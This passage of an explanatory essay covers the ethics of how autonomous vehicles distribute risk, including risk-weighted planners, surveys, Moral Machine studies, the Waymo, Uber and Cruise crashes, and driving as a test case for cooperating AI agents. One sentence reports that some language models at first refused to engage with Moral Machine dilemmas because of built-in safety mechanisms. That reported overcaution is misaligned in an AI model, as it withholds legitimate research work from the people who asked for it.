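In the invented example, the car could also wait for the lorry to go by. If waiting took 8 seconds and gave the cyclist and the passenger a risk of 0.1 each, it would be better under all three rules than either way of passing. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.5 would force the car to wait. The threshold would therefore protect this cyclist more than any rule for dividing up the risk of overtaking. But Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the threshold, because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

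Among valid paths, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is valid, it considers only risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. For the wide pass these are 0.7 and 0.2, and for the close pass 0.65 and 1.1. With equal weights, the wide pass scores 0.9 and the close pass 1.75, so the car passes wide. It would pass close only if J_E had less than one-eighteenth the weight of J_B.

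J_M is meant to protect the worst-off, but it measures harm instead of risk. It takes the worst injury that any possible collision could cause, however unlikely, and raises it to a power that engineers choose. Harm runs from 0 to 1, so a higher power shrinks J_M and keeps it from outweighing the tiny risks in the other terms. Both ways of passing leave some chance of a head-on crash with the lorry, so J_M could easily be the same for both and do nothing to protect the cyclist, even though she faces the highest risk in the table.

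J_R reduces the weight of the risk to people who are responsible for a danger. A road user who breaks a traffic rule gets a discount factor between 0 and just under 1, depending on the violation, and drivers of heavy vehicles always get a small one because of the danger they bring to the road. If a cyclist's factor were 0.5, her risk would count half as much in the average. (For this to work as described, the planner has to average J_R over all road users, as it does J_B, although the published formula leaves this out.)

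Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will deter people who would otherwise step in front of AVs because they know the cars will stop. It can deter only people who know about it and can act on that knowledge. A child who runs into the road doesn't know about the discount and can't act on it, but the planner would still give less weight to her safety because she broke the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the similar difficulty that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life.

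They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, and left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the AV's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with the selfish planner, while those to the AV were similar.

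Part of this result was predictable, because the same formula guided the planner and measured its success. Injuries in the simulated crashes are a more independent test, and by that measure the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the two measures to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

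### Risk from the other driver's position

A manoeuvre that an AV rates as safe can still startle someone else. For example, the AV might overtake a slower car through the driver's blind spot and pull in ahead with enough room, but the driver didn't know it was there and may swerve. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other people are about what the AV will do.

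They compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. The "egoistic" planner minimised risk as seen from the AV, the "altruistic" one minimised risk as seen by everyone else, and the "collective" one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective planner raised the AV's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the AV in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

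Driving considerately took little extra time. In the T-junction scenarios, the collective planner travelled about 1% less far on average than the egoistic one. In one merge, it pulled into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This supports the earlier argument for indicating early and holding a steady speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the earlier planner for calculating risk only from the AV's perspective. This is fair about uncertainty. They also say the planner ignores differences in severity, but its harm formula gave very different results for the cyclist and the car. Their own evidence is limited too. They set the uncertainty of other drivers by hand at low, moderate or high, because nobody yet has a good model of it. The other vehicles didn't react to the AV, and about 80% of the scenarios were variations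 on one T-junction. The percentages also describe a modelled cost, which may not correspond closely to injuries.

### Teaching a network to limit risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, took the harm formula and three of the principles from Geisslinger and colleagues (average risk, equality and worst harm) and used them to train a network by reinforcement learning. The network earns a reward for ordinary driving, but its total ethical cost has to stay below a limit:

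maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the network's policy, J its expected reward, D its expected ethical cost and η the limit on that cost. The aim is that extra progress can't outweigh the limit, just as it can't outweigh the top rule in a rulebook. In training, however, several simpler versions of the network failed to stay under the limit.

Li and Okhrin trained the network on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded, then tested it on 75 new ones. The table shows its average risk scores under the strictest limit and those of a network with no limit.

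| What the training limited | Risk to the AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the driving reward | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| The AV's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Risk to everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the benefit to other people came from limiting the AV's own risk, probably because a car that avoids crashes also avoids hitting people. Limiting everyone's risk helped further, but the scores varied so much between scenarios that 75 scenarios may be too few to establish the difference. Li and Okhrin also point out that the AV itself was safest when it limited everyone's risk. This was true under two of the three limits they tried, but under the loosest, the AV faced less risk when it limited only its own.

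In one test, the AV followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, much as in the invented example. The network without a risk limit tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while the one that limited everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

The ordinary reward still contains some odd values. The network loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Driving onto an empty verge is therefore penalized as heavily as running someone over, so protecting pedestrians depends almost entirely on the ethical limit. Limiting everyone's risk also did not always protect others better than limiting the AV's alone. In a simpler network that had no memory of earlier moments, it produced a higher risk to others (0.213 compared with 0.158 under the strictest limit).

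### Where people would put the car

Somebody has to choose the weights and limits. One option is to ask the public, as Krügel and Uhl did in the German survey mentioned earlier. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people a picture of an AV driving between two other road users. Participants could slide the AV to any of 99 positions. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Some participants had to imagine they were in the AV.

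People generally moved the AV closer to the vehicle with fewer occupants. For each extra person in the other vehicle, they shifted the AV by about 2 of the 99 steps when it was empty, and by about 1.6 when the participant was riding in it. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Participants riding in the AV therefore accepted a slightly higher chance of dying themselves to lower the chance of a crash that would kill more people. In a follow-up with some of the same participants, 92% understood that the middle was safest for them, so a misunderstanding is unlikely.

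Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The survey isn't a good test of how much protection people would give cyclists, because everyone died in every collision it described. In a real crash, the cyclist is far more likely to be hurt than the driver, which is the main reason for giving cyclists more room.

The sample is also less representative than it appears. Krügel and Uhl reported in a 2022 draft that 4,104 people took part but only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly. Those who passed may have been more comfortable with probabilities than the average German. Participants also risked nothing themselves, so Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with people who lose money if their car crashes.

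### Uncertain estimates, unlike harms and consent

All of these methods rely on estimates of very small risks. In the cyclist example, passing close had the lower total risk, but passing wide would have the lower total if the passenger's true risk in the wide pass were 0.65 instead of 0.8. To measure a risk of about one in a million, a company would need data from tens of millions of similar passes. But even with errors of this size, the close pass would still share the risk much less equally, so the case for passing wide doesn't depend on such precise figures.

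Another difficulty is that the risks involve different kinds of harm. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to say whether death is worse than a life-changing injury, and their formula predicts only the chance of a serious injury or worse, so a broken thigh bone counts as much as a death. A close pass that terrifies a cyclist but doesn't touch her counts only for the chance that the car would have hit her, although the fear may make her give up cycling. Engineers could add a term for fear, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to physical injury.

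The cyclist hasn't agreed to any of this. Krügel and Uhl mention the view that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have accepted it, and suggest that training software on the judgements of a representative sample could provide a kind of collective consent. They add that people would choose calmly and in advance, whereas drivers act on their own interests at the time. But a sample of mostly motorists can't consent on behalf of cyclists. Requiring individual consent isn't workable either, because any cyclist could then veto all traffic, including human-driven cars. It is more realistic to ask whether the cyclist could reasonably accept the whole arrangement, with the benefits and risks it brings her.

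A company also has a commercial reason to favour its passengers, since they pay and the cyclist doesn't. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues that fairness in distributing risk forbids firms from programming AVs to systematically put their occupants' interests ahead of those of people in other vehicles. His argument seems even stronger for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no airbags and put almost nobody else in danger. A company may still protect its passengers well, but not by shifting risk onto other people.

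### Approach speed outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

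Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's quick reaction made a great difference, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6. The claim is plausible, because if both braked at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car to hit her at that speed. But the car's impact speed comes from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give one.

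The comparison assumes a human who approaches at about the same speed and then reacts more slowly. It doesn't consider a driver who slows down before seeing anyone. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another depends on the difference between their squares. The distance the Waymo car used to slow from 17 mph to 6 would therefore have been enough to stop completely from:

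√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

So if Waymo's figures are right, at 15 mph the car would have stopped before reaching the girl, provided it was the same distance away when she appeared and responded equally well. Even the human driver in Waymo's comparison, who responds more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 13 mph, assuming response times of 0.3 seconds for the car and 0.6 for the human. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes 4 seconds longer, and the car had no passengers to delay on this trip.

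The car hit the girl where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet after a 15 mph zone ended. The NTSB hasn't published the car's speed inside that zone, so it may or may not have been speeding there. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that it probably had been, but that doesn't follow, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in the available distance by accelerating gently, at about 1 m/s².

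NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school at drop-off time, as well as whether it kept to posted limits, so obeying the limit wouldn't by itself show that the car was cautious enough. The agency's opening notice lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. These are visible signs that a child might run out, so an AV using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety should assume that a hidden pedestrian there could move at a child's running pace.

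The approach speed seems to have been an earlier and more important choice than the braking. Once the car was passing the queue at 17 mph, good braking could reduce the girl's injuries but not prevent the collision. Most people would consider a human driver careful for doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, which partly defends Waymo. But a planner can take account of the time, the school and a line of cars with children getting out, and an AV's passengers are unlikely to mind arriving a few seconds later.

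According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. The Straits Times mentioned the investigation again on 9 November but reported no outcome.

### The crash record

Researchers have to compare crash rates over many millions of miles to tell whether AVs are safer than human drivers, so two contacts with children can't settle the question. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and estimated human rates from police records for the same areas. They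 counted every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes that injured | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Cyclists | 82% lower |
| Motorcyclists | 82% lower |

Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 85% lower. People outside the car benefited too, which matters for the ethics of risk because it means Waymo hasn't achieved its low overall rate by protecting passengers at pedestrians' expense.

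The authors worked for the company whose cars they assessed, although others can check the public crash reports. They also compared the cars with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An AV could do much better than that average and still be less careful near a school than a good driver. The 56.7 million miles covered are too few to compare deaths. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance.

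Empty miles also complicate the figures, because an empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the total injury rate without making the driving safer. This doesn't affect the figures for pedestrians, but empty cars add to the traffic that pedestrians meet. If half of an AV's miles are empty, as nearly half of Waymo's recently were in California, each mile with a passenger requires two miles of driving. A pedestrian injury rate that is 8% of the human rate per mile then becomes 16% per mile with a passenger, and the 18% for cyclists becomes 36%. Both are still far below the rate for people driving themselves.

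The study is also old by industry standards. Waymo's cars now cover more than half the study's mileage every quarter in California alone, and the company has since added cities and, for a time, freeways. The results cover only Waymo's driving on surface streets in four cities, so they don't show how safe Tesla's or Apollo Go's cars are.

### When the total falls but some people's risk rises

AVs could make a city safer overall while exposing some people, such as road workers, to new risks. For example, an AV might misjudge a lorry and drive at speed between cones into a closed lane, a mistake human drivers rarely make.

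Suppose that replacing human drivers with AVs would cut serious injuries in a city from 100 a year to 30, but raise serious injuries among road workers from 1 to 3. If only the total matters, the city should make the change, because 70 fewer people would be seriously injured each year. It would be hard to tell those 70 people that they must be injured to keep road workers' risk from rising. But the road workers can reasonably ask why they should be worse off so that everyone else can be safer.

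The objection is weaker when everyone's risk falls. AVs will injure some people whom a human driver would not have hit, because AVs make different mistakes. But if each pedestrian's chance of injury drops by 92%, every pedestrian has a good reason beforehand to prefer AVs, including those whom an AV later injures. The road workers don't have this reason, because their risk has tripled.

Whether the new risk is justified depends largely on whether the company could remove it without losing the benefit. If keeping AVs away from roadworks would prevent the two extra injuries and leave the other savings intact, the lower total can justify having the AVs, but not driving them through closed lanes. If the risk could not be separated from the benefit, the city would have a stronger case for going ahead, but it would still owe the workers protection, such as better barriers, and a limit on how far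 their risk could rise. An average can hide a rise in risk for a small group, so regulators need crash rates for each group, including those as small as road workers and children getting off school buses.

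## Choosing when a collision cannot be avoided

Most of the risks a planner distributes never lead to crashes. Public debate about AVs has focused on a rarer case, the unavoidable collision, in which every manoeuvre still available to the vehicle would hit someone or something.

### From trolleys to cars

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think she may pull it. In another version there is no side track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. The numbers are the same, but most people think it would be wrong to push him. For Frances Kamm, who has written about these cases for decades, the problem is to explain why the bystander may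 kill one person to save five when a surgeon may not take a healthy patient's organs to save five others.

Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Kamm imagined something close to an AV as early as 1996. Her driverless ambulance had to be programmed in advance either to hit pedestrians if necessary when rushing dying patients to hospital, or never to do so. Newspapers began comparing driverless cars to the trolley problem around 2015. In the car version, the brakes have usually failed, and the choice is whether to swerve instead of whether to pull a switch. Swerving may also kill the car's own passenger, which gives buyers a stake in the answer.

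### Approving of a car but not wanting to buy it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

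People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of AV on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming an AV. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

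An invented example shows why Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Suppose a million people ride and walk equally often, and ten times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Each year, 10 people die if every car sacrifices its passenger, and 100 die if every car protects its passenger. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

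| | Other cars sacrifice their passengers | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **Her car sacrifices her** | 10 | 110 |
| **Her car protects her** | 0 | 100 |

Whatever other people choose, a person's risk is 10 in a million lower if her own car protects her. But if everyone chooses this kind of car, each person's risk rises from 10 to 100 in a million. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the speeding example.

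Governments often solve such problems with a law, but participants disliked that idea too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might cause deaths by delaying a safer technology. In the invented example, the law would save 90 lives a year. If AVs would also save 9,000 a year by crashing less often than people do, a one-year delay in adopting them would cause as many deaths as the law would prevent in a century.

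It is hard to know how much this would really put people off buying an AV. Participants earned 25 cents for answering questions about a product that nobody could buy, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. People have also ended up hailing robotaxis instead of buying AVs. The robotaxi company chooses the settings for its whole fleet, and few riders have probably asked whom the car would sacrifice. That weakens the purchase dilemma, although a company that expected its riders to care would still have a commercial reason to protect them first.

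### Forty million decisions

The same researchers, with several others, then built a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of an AV about to crash. In each picture, the crash would kill one of two groups of up to five characters, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

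The website varied nine factors. Of the 13 pictures, two focused on each of six factors: age, gender, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of characters. The software randomly varied the other three, which were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether that group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Since several factors changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis to separate their effects. For each factor, they calculated how much more often a group survived if it had a particular feature, averaged over the other factors.

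Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, as would happen if visitors favoured the young in about three-quarters of choices between the two. Visitors moderately favoured people who crossed legally. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, and weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and letting the car stay on course.

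Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters that differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Southern" cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

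With a sample this large, random error is small, but the visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The scenarios also assumed that the car could identify with certainty who was a child or a doctor and who would die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic.

### A third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that visitors could not ask for equal treatment. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When one group had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% chose to save the women. A second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. In another survey, 89.9% preferred an AV that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

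The Moral Machine team's reply pointed out that the first two options in the main survey mentioned killing and the third did not. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option less attractively. The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most sliders for gender and fitness ended up near the middle, but those for age leaned towards the young. The sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status, where visitors had spared high-status characters but then said status shouldn't matter. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's forced choices, which may have pulled the final settings towards those choices.

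Equal treatment also doesn't tell the car which way to steer if it must hit either a man or a woman. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore offered 102 people specific rules that ignore personal characteristics: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose staying on course 76% of the time it was offered, random choice 67%, and alternation 61%.

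| How the survey worded the impartial option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

People want impartiality on gender however the question is worded. Support for impartiality on age fell as the option became more specific, and most participants in the smallest study wanted to save the child. The three samples differed, so wording may not explain the whole decline. It would still be rash to claim that the public has a settled view on age.

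The simplest rule, always staying on course, can also kill more people than necessary. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and staying on course would kill both. In such a case, they suggest ruling out the option with more deaths and choosing at random between the other two.

### Putting the same cases to language models

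Researchers have since given Moral Machine cases to language models. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, tested four, including GPT-4, and found that they mostly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. But they held their preferences more uncompromisingly. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a 2024 follow-up, covered 52 models and found that proprietary models and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human judgements. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

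The largest test is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 model configurations of 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters. Each faced 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios. Takemoto calculated the strength of its nine preferences and measured their distance D from the worldwide human averages. Distance fell as size S rose:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, and halving the distance would take a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models in this distance. Reasoning at length before answering also brought models closer, especially among smaller models.

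Takemoto calls this improved moral judgement, but that depends on the human averages being a good target. They come from forced choices, so a model gets closer to them by favouring executives over homeless people, a preference that visitors rejected when they set the sliders. Averaging across the world also hides the differences between clusters. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, a 2025 study of fine-tuned models, reports that other models often refused to engage with the dilemmas at first because of built-in safety mechanisms.

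A chatbot answering a questionnaire is a long way from a car choosing a path, but *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a policy for collisions trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences and evaluated on 200 scenarios that people had annotated. The method first fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a score r so that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

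If 75% of people would save the child, the child's outcome scores about 1.1 higher. A policy that picks the outcome with the highest score would save the child every time, so the quarter of people who disagreed would have no effect on what the car did. People who wanted age ignored would also have no effect, unless they had been given that option.

### Should these cases guide design?

The argument that they should has five steps:

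1. With millions of AVs on the road, some will face collisions they cannot avoid.
2. Each car will do something in that situation, and its designers settle in advance what that is.
3. Deciding who is harmed is a moral choice.
4. If the public finds the choice unacceptable, people will refuse AVs and lose the safety benefits.
5. Designers and regulators should therefore find out how people judge such cases and take account of it.

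Critics of the first step say that the cases are too rare to matter, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² or use the same grip to move sideways, and needs to move 2 metres to miss a pedestrian. At 30 mph it needs about 12.8 metres to stop and 10.1 metres to swerve. These figures leave out the response time, which adds the same distance to both. The pedestrian must first appear between those two distances for steering to save her when braking can't, and the car crosses that 2.7-metre gap in 0.2 seconds. At 20 mph the car needs less distance to stop than to swerve, so steering has no advantage. At 70 mph the gap is about 46 metres, but there are few pedestrians on motorways. This helps to explain why the Moral Machine's illustration has the brakes fail.

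Awad and colleagues reply that society has to agree on an answer however rare the cases are. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the software needs a decision rule even if the situation never arises. This is true in that any planner will produce some path, but the rule could be as simple as braking hard while staying in the lane. If the cases are rare, engineers would save more lives by working on detection or approach speed.

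A second objection is that a real car can't predict the outcome of a collision with certainty. Suppose two pedestrians are ahead and one is to the side. If the car brakes in a straight line, it will hit the two at a speed that gives each a 20% chance of dying, or 0.4 expected deaths. If it swerves, it will have less grip for braking and hit the third person faster, with a 60% chance of killing her. A planner that minimised expected deaths would stay in lane here, but would swerve in the Moral Machine's version, where everyone hit dies. A detection error could also change which option it chooses.

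Third, the bystander at the switch decides alone and on the spot, and philosophers usually set aside the legal consequences for her. Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that AV crashes differ on each point. Engineers, companies and regulators make the decision together, long before any crash, and they can be held responsible for it. Unlike the bystander, they can also change the situation, for example by making the car approach more slowly, which could prevent the collision. A manufacturer that considers only whom the car should hit overlooks such options.

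The fourth objection is that surveys should not decide these questions. According to Nyholm, John Harris argues that society should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons, and that cars should not pass sentence on people. Nassim JafariNaimi objects that the cases reduce ethics to counting. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, but they argue that even a rule all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it.

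Nyholm defends the comparison on different grounds. He thinks ethics should combine several methods, and that trolley cases are useful even where they differ from real crashes, because working out the differences shows what matters. Geoff Keeling went further in 2019, rejecting the arguments that trolley-like crashes won't happen and that real crashes differ too much morally from trolley cases. He holds that trolley cases can inform the design of AVs.

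There is a good case for a limited version of Keeling's view, in which the cases are used to test principles. Holding everything else fixed can reveal whether a person's age or her distance from the original danger should count at all, and designers have to settle that question even for a planner that weighs probabilities. But this doesn't justify programming cars to follow the majority's answers, and the surveys with a third option suggest that the majority wouldn't want that either.

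### The German rules

Germany was the first country to issue official guidance on these choices. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by personal features such as age or gender in an unavoidable accident. Awad and colleagues point out that this rule clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young.

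Rule 9 is harder to interpret on the number of victims. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reasoned that such programming could be acceptable if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Suppose a car must hit either three people or one, and none of the four knows beforehand which position she will be in. If the car always spares the larger group, each has a 1 in 4 chance of dying. If it tosses a coin, each has a 1 in 2 chance. All four would therefore choose in advance to have the car spare the larger group.

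That reasoning works only if people don't know which group they are likely to be in. Someone who always cycles alone is much more likely to be the one person sacrificed than one of the three saved, so the rule could raise her risk while lowering everyone else's. Rule 9 gives her some protection by adding that people who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who aren't involved. For example, a car would not be allowed to mount the pavement and kill a bystander to save its passengers.

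German law adopted part of this in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires an AV to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If every option causes harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The Act has no rule on whether the car may hit one person to save three. The ban applies only when the danger is unavoidable, so a car can still slow down for children because they are more likely to run into the road.

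### What the software chose in Tempe and San Francisco

Two of the most closely investigated crashes involving self-driving cars did not pose dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. In Tempe in 2018, the Uber test car didn't have to choose between victims, because braking earlier would have put nobody at more than slight risk. The ethical choice was in two design decisions that the NTSB described, the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems could interfere with each other.

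A rough calculation suggests that without the one-second delay, the car would have hit Elaine Herzberg at about 27 mph instead of 39, with less than half the energy. This assumes that the car was doing 43 mph with 22 metres to go when the software recognised the emergency, and that the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act and then slowed it at 7 m/s². Herzberg might still have died, but a pedestrian's chance of surviving is much better at the lower speed. An all-or-nothing test of whether braking can prevent a crash does not take that difference into account.

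The main issue in the San Francisco crash was what a car should do after hitting someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. According to California's DMV, it then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

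Cruise explained the cause the next month in a report to NHTSA recalling 950 vehicles. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. Pulling over after a minor bump is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash, but this design let the car move before anyone had located the injured person.

Suppose a car that stays put after a crash on a city street has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing another serious injury, and moving it would almost certainly injure anyone trapped beneath it. Staying put is then safer whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far above that threshold if a pedestrian was in front of the car just before the impact and the sensors can no longer find her. Cruise changed its software so that its cars would stay put after similar crashes.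 The DMV had already suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

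## What driving shows about norms in other AI agents

AI agents built on language models now trade, negotiate and write code for people, and some deal with agents that other companies made. Like an AV in a new city, such an agent has to fit in with others it never trained with, so researchers who study how AI agents might cooperate often use examples from driving.

### Why driving makes a good test case

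Road users are going to different places and would rather not wait, but their interests mostly coincide. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that if two AVs share a road, the harm of a collision far outweighs anything either could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Anyone can also check whether drivers follow a rule by filming a junction and counting who gives way, whereas the terms of a business negotiation are usually secret.

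*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses self-driving cars to illustrate four things cooperation requires. One is understanding, such as judging whether a pedestrian looking at her phone has noticed the car. Another is communication, such as reading a police officer's wave, the kind of signal the Waymo car may have failed to interpret in the November traffic break. Drivers also need to make commitments that others believe. If car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, car B may make room only if A commits to moving on and not staying in B's lane. Finally, institutions such as congestion charges can leave a whole population of drivers better off.

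The same four headings apply to much larger problems. Dafoe and colleagues discuss driving alongside pandemic preparation, which requires governments to report outbreaks honestly and keep promises to share supplies.

They also thought AI research had spent too much effort on games of pure conflict, such as chess and two-player poker. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that about 10–15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. These games are mathematically convenient, but agents can't learn to cooperate by playing them. Agents can learn to cooperate by driving, even though they still have some things to disagree about.

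### An ambulance behind two customs

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when agents that follow different countries' driving customs share a road. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training each further on a set of examples. One copy learned the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. GPT-4, a newer model, wrote the examples as questions and answers, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

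In each simulation, the two copies drove on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. A third model turned a picture of the scene into a written description, and each driver replied with an action such as "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the two moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

| Models driving the two cars | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without extra training | 2 of 40 | 5% |
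| One American-trained, one Indian-trained | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |

Each trained model had learned a good rule, but together they did far worse than models that had learned neither rule. The untrained models probably did well because copies of the same model tend to choose the same side.

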